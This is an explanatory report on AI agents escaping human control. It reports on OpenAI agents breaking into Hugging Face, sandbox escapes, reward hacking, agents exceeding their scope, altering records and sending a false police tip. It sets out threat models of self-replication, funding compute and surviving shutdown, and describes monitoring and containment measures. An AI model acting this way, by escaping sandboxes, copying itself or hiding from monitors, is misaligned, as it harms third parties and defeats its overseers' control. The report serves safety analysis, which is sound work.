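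The cases that companies disclose can't give a general rate either. If the 80 alleged incidents at OpenAI came from a million runs, the rate would be 0.008%, about a thousandth of AISI's. But most of those runs would have been ordinary work, often with no internet access, and OpenAI's count includes only the incidents it found. If it missed nine out of ten, the true rate would be ten times higher.

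The total also depends on whether one counts agents or incidents. The attack on Hugging Face was one incident, but about 700 agents took part. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, 2.3% of them would have taken part. Even this percentage would be misleading, because one agent's discovery led hundreds of others to join.

The number of known cases will probably grow as companies search their records. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many may turn out to be harmless. More disclosures would not by themselves mean that agents were getting worse, since many concern events from months earlier.

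### Four causes

Misconfiguration contributed to OpenAI's two best-documented cases. Before the July attack, OpenAI had connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared system, and the September run had a gap in its network limits. These errors explain how agents could reach the outside world, but not why an agent looked for a way out.

Some of the attacks could have happened because the agents mistakenly believed they were in a simulation. If an agent is told to attack a practice network and the operator accidentally connects it to the internet, the agent may mistake a real company for part of the exercise. This is a poor explanation for the attack on Hugging Face, where one agent described what it had found as evidence of a "real" breach. It is an even worse explanation for the agents that recognised the copy of Epoch AI's website.

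The best-supported explanation for the Hugging Face attack is the pursuit of a test score. Training rewards a model for passing tests, and an agent can learn to look for anything that produces a pass, which is called reward hacking. Impossible tasks make this worse, because an agent that won't give up has only illegitimate methods left. The model that left fake notes for its graders is another likely example of reward hacking.

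Disregard of scope means an agent recognises a limit and ignores it. METR found this repeatedly in the agents' reasoning. This differs from pursuing a score, because an agent could pursue a high score and still stay within its task, as the one that refused to join the attack did. Clearer instructions might have helped in AISI's tests, but ExploitGym's instructions already limited agents to the specified flaw.

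### Engineering failure or early loss of control?

OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. On this view, the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an engineering failure, in which OpenAI gave impossible tasks to a model trained to persist, removed its safeguards and did not act on warnings. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved with some caution.

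Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the same events as "significant loss of control". He points out that agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure as well as breaking into Hugging Face (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). The agents also knew they were exceeding their task, worked together on a large scale, altered records and told nobody. OpenAI itself calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in August that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to thezvi.

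The disagreement is partly about what "loss of control" means. A UN scientific panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's situation between 8 and 19 July fits that definition. It does not meet a stricter one, under which regaining control must be very costly or impossible, because OpenAI shut down the models within days of finding out. Rebuilding the affected systems was expensive but successful.

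The two readings also explain different things, the first why the agents had the opportunity and the second why they took it. A secure network would have protected Hugging Face from these agents, but it would not have made them stay within the limits of their task. However, METR's evidence suggests the agents were trying to pass a test, which is a much narrower aim than independence from their operators.

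If engineering failures are the main cause, such cases should become rare as developers secure their networks and remove impossible tasks. The September run is evidence against that, because it happened during an ordinary search task after OpenAI had tightened its security. But it involved only one agent, and OpenAI noticed it in minutes rather than days. To show whether the problem is shrinking, developers would have to publish the date of each incident and the number of runs they had checked.

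## Could online agents pass permanently out of human control?

Today's agents probably couldn't escape human control permanently, although they can already do some of what an escape would require. In tests, they have copied AI models onto machines they broke into. OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But nobody has shown an agent that can support itself and keep running while people try to stop it.

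In February, before the attack, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes these abilities harder to measure.

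For agents to pass permanently out of human control, five conditions must all hold:

1. The agents act against their operators' wishes.
2. They obtain computing power and money.
3. They keep copies of themselves running.
4. They survive attempts to stop them.
5. They gain enough influence to do lasting harm.

An agent that escapes but can't pay for a server stops running when the server is shut off. Researchers have tested self-copying far more thoroughly than any other condition for permanent loss of control, and there is almost no direct evidence about lasting influence.

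### METR's rogue replication model

METR set out the best-known version of this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024). In this scenario, a model gets out of its developer's control through theft, a leak or its own escape. It earns money, buys or rents chips and runs more copies of itself, spread over many hidden sites so that the authorities can't shut them all down at once. Together, the copies could eventually do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

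Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to online agents passing permanently out of human control. They estimated that agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by taking 5% of the market for email fraud in which criminals pose as a victim's boss or supplier. But they did not show that agents could overcome all the ordinary barriers, and the agents of 2024 were nowhere near able to run a criminal business for months.

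*Personality Self-Replicators* describes one kind of escape, in which agents copy only their instructions, memory and software, and keep sending requests to a company's model. These agents would have much less to copy than agents that also copy their model, but the company could stop them by closing their accounts. As open-weight models improve, more of these agents could run their own models.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and "insider infiltration". Sourbut, who helped create a test of self-replication, says that only breaking in and breaking out have happened so far. In July, OpenAI's agents got out onto the internet and into Hugging Face, but they still depended on a model that OpenAI could switch off.

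In September 2026, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like July's, but more capable, could take over the internet with "a persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

Such warnings can also lead people to mistake ordinary technical failures for rogue AI. After technology failures at several large organisations in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. The explanations so far are a router installation at the Federal Aviation Administration, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

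### Would agents try to escape?

Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes a simulation in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive when told it was being shut down. In other tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, some models sabotaged the code meant to turn them off.

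When AISI introduced a self-replication test in 2025, it suggested that the main barrier to escape might be models' lack of ability rather than their lack of motivation. Later that year, it reported no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The two statements are compatible because researchers had usually given the model a reason to escape in the worrying experiments.

An ordinary job can also give an agent a reason to copy itself. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put 21 agents in realistic working environments without telling them to replicate, and measured how far they exceeded the number of copies allowed. It found that the risk was widespread but highly dependent on context. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services an agent has to maintain, so starting extra copies would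 help the agent do its job. An agent that does this has broken a limit without trying to get away from its operator.

The July attack fits this pattern, because the agents were trying to pass a test rather than to escape OpenAI's control. This is only partly reassuring, since an agent that will do anything to finish a task has a reason to keep running until it finishes.

The first condition may also offer no protection if someone releases an agent deliberately. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents than about agents turning on their operators. A criminal could launch a self-copying agent to steal money and then be unable to call it back.

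### Can agents copy themselves?

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) breaks self-replication into four abilities:

- Obtaining the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from wherever the developer keeps them.
- Obtaining money or computing power.
- Installing a working copy on a new machine.
- Keeping access to that machine and avoiding a return to human control.

The benchmark's 20 evaluations run in isolated environments, with simulated versions of services such as payment processors. AISI tested seven models in the first round. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the evaluations, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest versions. This score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so an agent can reach 50% by succeeding on about 7% of its attempts. That success rate may be enough for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one that gets caught the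 first time it fails.

The models were good at ordering suitable cloud computers and sending cryptocurrency, and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely. Some failures occurred because models noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped steps that seemed unethical, so the scores may understate what they could do.

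AISI later compared older and newer models on 11 of the 20 evaluations. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running.

AISI considered these models unlikely to replicate in real conditions, because they would have to complete all the stages in sequence without being noticed. If an agent had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try. The models of late 2026 are much more capable and would probably score higher, but the same caveat applies to them.

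In a May 2026 test, Palisade Research told agents to break into computers with deliberate security flaws, copy a model and its software onto them, and start the copy. *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Both were copying Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than themselves. Qwen models copying their own weights succeeded in 6% to 33% of attempts, depending on the version, and a successful copy could then make another. At a 33% success rate, a copy would need three attempts on average to reproduce on these vulnerable machines.

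Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian that it might soon be impossible to shut down a rogue AI because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who did not take part in the study, agreed that the study was probably the first of its kind but compared its test environments to "soft jelly". He also noted that malware has been copying itself for decades.

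Anthropic then examined household devices, which often have poor security. On 12 October 2026, it published its conclusion that small models, with under 30 billion parameters, might be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate (The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*). These models could already do many of the steps separately but couldn't reliably complete the whole sequence.

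In the main experiment, GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached eight simulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* notes that GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device, rather than copying itself. Models small enough to run on cheap devices aren't yet capable enough to manage the spread. Anthropic stressed that it had not shown a rogue AI spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

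### Could agents pay for their own computing?

A population of agents outside human control has to buy its computing power or steal it. If it buys computing with money from freelance work, and spends everything it earns on more copies, then each month its size is multiplied by

F = (1 − *d*) × *n* × *a* × *w* / *C*

Here *n* is the number of jobs each copy attempts in a month, *a* is the share clients accept, *w* is the price of an accepted job, *C* is the monthly cost of running one copy, and *d* is the share of income lost to closed accounts and frozen payments. The population grows if F is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

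In the table, each copy attempts 100 jobs a month and the population loses 20% of its income. The numbers are invented, but the acceptance rates are close to the Remote Labor Index scores of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

| Situation | Price per job | Share accepted | Monthly cost per copy | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | $100 | 15% | $2,000 | 0.6 |
| Better agent | $100 | 40% | $2,000 | 1.6 |
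| Competition halves the price | $50 | 40% | $2,000 | 0.8 |
| Computing costs halve too | $50 | 40% | $1,000 | 1.6 |
| Competition halves the price again | $25 | 40% | $1,000 | 0.8 |

Cheaper computing helps a population of escaped agents only for a while, because honest companies run agents too and their costs also fall. Competition then pushes the price of the work towards what it costs an honest company. With *d* at 20%, escaped agents would have to run at least 20% more cheaply than their honest rivals to survive. They would save on taxes and owners' profits, but they would have to spend more on hiding and would probably run on a weaker model.

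Human freelancers also compete for this work, especially those who use agents themselves. A designer who corrects an agent's work before delivering it can satisfy most clients. A supplier that fails on six jobs in ten soon gets bad reviews, and if those reviews cut the better agent's work from 100 jobs a month to 50, F falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

Even in the favourable case, growth can't last. At an F of 1.6, 100 copies would become about 28,000 within a year and attempt 2.8 million jobs a month, but they would run out of clients or force down prices long before that. The agents that have run real businesses mostly lost money, even with bank accounts and helpful staff, so an F above 1 from honest work still looks some way off.

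An agent that commits fraud doesn't need satisfied clients, and a few large thefts could pay to run many copies. But the stolen money would have to pass through banks or exchanges before it could pay for computing, and their identity checks remain one of the harder obstacles for agents without a human sponsor.

Stealing computing power would bring *C* close to zero, but the easiest machines to steal are very slow. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second. If a freelance job took a million tokens, they would need about 30 days to finish it. Owners of faster machines are more likely to monitor them and notice when somebody else is using them.

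### Could people shut them down?

Sceptics point out that every copy runs on a machine that someone owns, powers, connects and repairs. Agents can't manufacture chips or replace a failed power supply. They could hire people to do some of this, but that costs money and leaves records. An internet provider can also disconnect a machine without knowing anything about the agent on it.

Capable models are also hard to hide. O'Reilly estimates that an agent would have to send about 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it copied itself to a new machine, and he doubts it could do so unnoticed. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, ten times as much. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so running a full-size copy would take at least two of these expensive servers.

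Researchers disagree about whether sellers could stop escaped agents from buying or renting servers. A few large cloud companies could check their customers fairly easily. But many smaller firms also sell or rent servers, and checking every transaction would be much harder, especially if agents used people or companies as fronts.

An agent that depends on human hardware also doesn't necessarily need the owner's consent. The owner of a hijacked machine may keep it powered and connected for years without knowing it was hijacked. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) notes that shutting down one infected computer wouldn't be enough if working copies existed elsewhere. The traffic that O'Reilly describes would expose an agent only on networks that someone is watching, and OpenAI overlooked a great deal of unusual activity on its own.

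Whether the population grows depends on how quickly people remove copies. Anthropic thinks replicating models might take days to double in number. If the population doubled every five days without any removals, cleaning 10% of infected machines each day would stretch the doubling time to about three weeks. At 13% the population would stop growing, and at higher rates it would shrink. An agent that adapted to each defence could keep the removal rate down, but an automatic update to a popular device could remove most of the copies at once.

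Removing every last copy would be far more difficult, but permanent survival would be a catastrophe only if the remaining copies could also do serious harm. A few slow copies on forgotten devices would literally be beyond anyone's control but would do little damage. AISI describes the possible effects as ranging from a "particularly malignant spam bot" to costly cyber attacks.

### Agents that never leave the developer's systems

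An agent inside an AI company faces quite different obstacles from one outside. It doesn't need to earn money or move its weights, because the company already supplies the computing power and runs thousands of copies.

| | Outside the developer's systems | Inside the developer's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Agents must buy or steal it | The developer supplies it |
| Model weights | Agents must copy them out or use an open-weight model | Already in place |
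| Who can stop them | Many owners, providers and police forces | The developer |
| Agents' main weakness | Little income and slow machines | One organisation can turn everything off |
| Main danger for people | Nobody controls all the machines | The developer doesn't notice |

In a May 2026 report, METR examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin a "rogue deployment", in which they run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one. The motive came from training that rewards agents for appearing to solve a problem by any available method. Agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks.

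METR also thought such a deployment would probably fail once the company investigated or tried to shut it down, as BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?* explains. The events of July fit both parts of this assessment, because OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for days but lost their access once staff responded.

Inside a developer, the fourth condition therefore depends mainly on how closely the company watches its agents. That could become a problem as agents do more of the work, because an agent could hide its activity among that of thousands of others, and the company may use other agents to watch for it. Agents that help build the next model might also influence how it behaves, which would give them a way to persist after being shut down. There is no evidence that any agent has done this.

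### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest sceptical argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity and the internet did, but slowly enough for people to adapt. In World Bank slides of the same title, Narayanan says the transformation will take decades. On preparation for catastrophic risks, he says "we have work to do but we're on track".

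The pace is slow because of diffusion, the process by which people and organisations adopt a technology. A company can release a new model overnight, but a hospital needs years to test it, change its procedures and train its staff. Narayanan's evidence includes the low use of the reasoning models that OpenAI released in 2024. O'Reilly quotes him as saying that, about a year later, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users used them on a given day.

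That example also shows how quickly a bottleneck can disappear. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the type of model for its users. Within days, Sam Altman said that the share of users who used reasoning each day had risen to 7% among free users and 24% among paying users. The example doesn't refute Narayanan's argument, since changing a default setting is much easier than changing a hospital, but it isn't strong evidence for decades of delay either.

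Narayanan and Kapoor's most important distinction for the fifth condition is between capability and power. A system's power depends on what people allow it to do, and Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will continue to decide that. An agent should have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone gives it a major one, so dangerous behaviour ought to show up while the damage is still small. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, also summarises their view that controlling AI will become a growing share of people's jobs.

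Their main recommendation is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. Against escaped agents, this would include backups, faster security updates and ways to isolate damaged systems. These measures work equally well against a criminal, a state or an AI model, and they don't require anyone to predict which will attack. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that policymakers have to react nimbly to effects they can't foresee, instead of trying to prevent all harm.

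Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things worse. For example, restricting advanced AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to find flaws or build defences. Their argument is strong for harms society can survive and learn from, but weaker if the first serious failure is too large to repair, or if agents behave well in minor roles and differently in major ones.

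### Why the conditions might be met together

If the five conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all five holding would be about 3%. But they are probably not independent, because a more capable agent would be better at earning money, installing copies, avoiding detection and gaining influence.

Suppose there is an even chance that agents become highly capable. If they do, each condition has a 90% chance of holding, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Every condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold rises to about 30%. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a long list of conditions is much less reassuring when one development could satisfy them all.

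Some people expect agents to become more capable, more numerous and more relied upon at the same time. They argue that companies will run more copies of agents because they are useful, give them more access and stop keeping staff who can do the same work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the inference that AI resembles earlier technologies because its impacts arrive gradually. A gradual change can still leave people with much less control than before.

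Narayanan's own expectations may support part of this. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which he seems to describe a future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. The executives would still be formally in charge, but one who always follows an AI system's advice and can no longer judge it has little real control.

Dependence also makes agents harder to shut down. OpenAI could turn off its research model within days partly because no customer relied on it. Turning off a model that handled a country's payments or hospital records could do more immediate harm than leaving it on, even if people had begun to distrust it. In that case, an agent wouldn't have to hide or pay for its own computing, because its users would work to keep it running.

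Organisations would be more resilient to losing control of their agents if they kept the ability to work without AI, but competition discourages this. A company that keeps enough trained staff to take over from its agents has to keep paying them, and a rival without those staff can charge less.

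## How well do sandboxes and access limits hold agents back?

Sandboxes and access limits reduce the harm agents can do, but they don't reliably contain the most capable ones. When OpenAI had its own agents test its defences in autumn 2026, some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. Developers also limit who can use their strongest hacking tools, but they publish few figures on how often their safeguards block legitimate work.

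### One coding job under six limits

Suppose the shop owner's website charges too much postage on heavy orders. A coding agent has to find the fault, correct it and put the new version online. It needs the website's code, an updated postage program, the courier's current rates and the right to change the live site. The owner could set six limits:

| Limit | What it guards against | What it costs |
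|---|---|---|
| An isolated machine with a copy of the code | Damage to the live site or the owner's files | The agent can't see a fault that appears only with real orders |
| No network access by default | Leaks of customer data and attacks on other sites | The agent can't download the postage program or look up rates |
| A list of approved sites | Contact with anyone but the courier and the program's supplier | The agent can't read a forum post that explains the fault |
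| A login that expires in an hour and opens only this code | Access to customer records, or later use of a stolen login | The agent gets stuck if the job runs long or the fault is elsewhere |
| A person's approval before publication | A wrong price that every customer sees | A fix that is ready at 1 a.m. waits until the owner wakes up |
| Activity logs and an automatic stop | A harmful run that continues unnoticed | False alarms interrupt honest work |

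An agent restricted to a list of approved sites may still be able to reach places that aren't on the list if an approved site accepts uploads or fetches other pages on request. Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web tools, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

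Narrow credentials matter most after another limit has failed. An agent that gets out of its machine still can't read the customer records if its login gives access only to the website's code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reduced "standing privileges", the rights an account holds even when it isn't using them.

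Human approval works best when the person has only a few decisions to make and can judge each one. If an agent asks a shop owner to approve each of 200 commands, at 30 seconds each, approval takes 100 minutes, and the owner will probably soon stop reading carefully. Asking once, before publication, takes far less time, but the owner can't judge code. A list of 20 sample orders with the old and new postage would be much easier to check.

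### Alerts and automatic stops

Logs prevent harm only if a person or program checks them in time. Each step of a harmful run can look innocent by itself, so OpenAI now tracks the direction of a whole session and can pause it, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

OpenAI's monitoring uses classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the order of events. Help Net Security reports that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work that OpenAI monitors. At that rate, monitoring Anthropic's $20,000 C compiler project would have cost about $4,000.

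Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 runs a day, and ten of them involve a violation. If the monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other runs, automatically stopping every flagged run would interrupt about 100 legitimate runs to end nine harmful ones. That is worthwhile if the violations are break-ins at other companies, but not if they are trivial.

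OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they must pause the activity. An agent could therefore carry on for about an hour. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from that attack, so an unfamiliar attack would be a harder test.

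A fast alert also achieves little if the stop fails, as it did in September, when staff took about two and a half hours to end a run by hand. Shutting down a whole model would be harder than ending one run, because large models operate across data centres that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of them (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

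### Why isolation depends on the whole system

A well-built sandbox can fail because of something it connects to. OpenAI had tested the sandbox that its agents escaped in July and had turned off internet access for many tasks. But some agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that downloaded programs over its own internet connection. Many sandboxes shared this service, and agents used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, but by 8 July agents had found another way through it.

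Every service a sandbox depends on adds a possible flaw. If it depends on 20 services and each has a 1% chance of a serious weakness, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. The services also keep changing. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the company's training environments, according to the Greek site InfoCom (2026).

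The system also includes outside contractors. On 29 July the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about a hacking exercise in which a wrong setting had connected OpenAI's models to the internet. The made-up target's name happened to match a real web address, and a model treated the real site as part of the exercise and broke into it. OpenAI's improvements to its own network could not have prevented this, because the fault was in the contractor's test environment.

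OpenAI now builds its controls so that breaking into a single sandbox or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. If two independent barriers each fail 5% of the time, both fail only 0.25% of the time. A single wrong setting that affects both would remove most of that benefit. July's agents also got out by combining several unknown flaws. Extra barriers still give monitors more time to notice an attempt.

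### Why an instruction is not a barrier

Instructions can change what an agent tries to do, but they don't remove its ability to do something else. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting an online form but submitted it anyway. In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* describes the tip as a false murder report to the Philadelphia police. According to The Tribune, the police never received it through the normal process because a filter marked it as spam.

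A sandbox's good record with weaker models is poor evidence that it will hold a stronger one. In an internal test, OpenAI told a model to post its results on the NanoGPT speedrun only to Slack, the company's messaging system. This conflicted with the contest's rules, which were to post on the public site GitHub, and the model followed the contest's rules. OpenAI reports that the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post there. Earlier models had given up sooner, which is partly why the sandbox had seemed secure.

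Zvi Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that something has already gone badly wrong when a model knowingly looks for a way out, whether or not it finds one. Counting failed attempts as well as escapes would give developers an earlier warning.

An instruction can even make matters worse. In the Irregular case, the models had been wrongly told they had no internet access, which made it more reasonable for them to treat a real website as part of the exercise.

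Instructions still help. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during the ExploitGym hacking test by a factor of more than 100. If 600 of 30,000 agents would otherwise have attacked, a hundredfold drop would leave six. But in July one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others, so even six could be too many without a secure network.

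Giving agents a legitimate way to stop may help as much as telling them what not to do. Before the attack, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

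### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI tightened its controls in four steps:

- **July:** It paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each piece of work separately before letting it resume (OpenAI says this caused "great cost and delays").
- **August:** It stopped reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and isolated untrusted code more strictly.
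- **September:** After an agent got online on 20 September, it paused training and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, but said it would never resume training the model involved.
- **October:** It announced on the 23rd that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. They use an "offline world" of stored web pages and simulated services instead.

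Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. Besides repairing one setting, OpenAI had teams of agents search for other weaknesses. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, ways out of virtual machines and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Before training resumed, OpenAI fixed weaknesses, reported flaws to the software's maintainers and improved its shutdown system, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

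OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that set off an alarm, and an alarm helps only if someone can stop the agent quickly. Eleven days is also a short time to show that a complicated system is secure.

The offline world already existed before the September failure. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that the agent had found a way out of it. OpenAI has since become better at enforcing the separation. It has reserved computing power to keep testing its defences, and the results are now part of the safety case it needs before training or evaluation can go ahead.

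On 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic cut live internet access across its internal evaluations and moved some public tests offline or stopped running them. It is also moving its internal agents to central, isolated infrastructure and correcting training tasks that rewarded models for getting around restrictions. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) notes that the problem also appeared in internal use outside formal tests. Anthropic's new detection tools blocked every case it had reported, but it already knew about those cases.

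Neither company has set a measurable condition for restoring internet access. Anthropic will wait until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. OpenAI will wait until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it did not describe those safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A useful condition might require a set number of hours of outside testing without an escape, and proof that an automatic stop works within minutes.

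The restrictions have not stopped new releases. Willison (2026) was trying GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than seven weeks after OpenAI resumed training. This timing doesn't show how much of the model's training took place offline.

### Should the strongest models stay offline?

The case for keeping models offline is strongest during training. A model in development may not have finished its safety training, as OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Developers also run such models in very large numbers, so even a rare fault can do a lot of damage. Live access brings little immediate benefit because no customer is waiting for the result, and OpenAI says that training and most evaluations don't need the live internet.

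One objection is cost. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating data centres from the internet would require research teams to work on site, wherever the data centres are. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that he also questioned whether the extra security would justify the expense. OpenAI's offline world is less drastic because it cuts off the environments in which models act rather than whole data centres. Adler's doubts were mainly about a company doing this alone, and Anthropic has since accepted some of the same costs.

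It is harder to make a sandbox realistic. In the coding job, an agent could learn to read postage rates from a stored page, but it would learn less about what to do when the courier's site rejects a request, changes its prices halfway through or asks for a login, unless a designer had simulated these events. OpenAI argues that tests are more useful when they resemble the environments and long working times of actual use. If tests leave these conditions out, customers may be the first to discover how a model behaves in them.

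Anthropic's incidents provide evidence both for and against testing agents in simulations. An imitation form would have revealed that Haiku 4.5 ignored the instruction to stop, without any risk to a real website. But in another test, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's scientific software and exploited a flaw to run commands on the server. A simulation might not have contained that error or flaw, so testers could have missed the model's misbehaviour.

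Developers could reduce the conflict by widening access in stages. They could train and first test a model offline, then let it read a few sites whose owners have agreed, and later let it write to those sites. Each stage would need the same monitoring as the finished product. Banning internet access for finished models would be much harder to justify, because the shop owner's agent and many agents that defend computer networks would lose most of their value.

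### Limits on who can use a model

Anthropic releases its most capable model under two names with different safeguards. Fable 5.2 is generally available, while security teams have to apply to use the advanced hacking abilities of Mythos 5.2. When Fable's filters flag a hacking request, the older Opus 4.8 usually answers it, and Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests. Customers then get weaker help instead of a refusal, though those who use the model through their own software have to set up this fallback themselves.

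On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research with tools, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, so Fable's safeguards seem to lower performance only slightly on that kind of work. Anthropic gives only Mythos's scores for hacking and protein design, where the loss is probably larger because the filters cover those fields.

OpenAI limits which customers can use its strongest hacking tools. It introduced automated identity checks for security workers in February 2026. By April it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected customers in its Daybreak Red programme. OpenAI planned to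 extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks, according to Mehraj's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

An identity check doesn't show what a customer will do, and it doesn't protect against a stolen account or a dishonest employee. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI therefore accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks by default and checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the customer has permission to do.

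Account monitoring reduces customers' privacy somewhat. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default so it can look for misuse. It plans to offer large customers automated monitoring of data that stays in their own storage, which would help a hospital or law firm that can't let a supplier keep its records.

### How often do safeguards block honest work?

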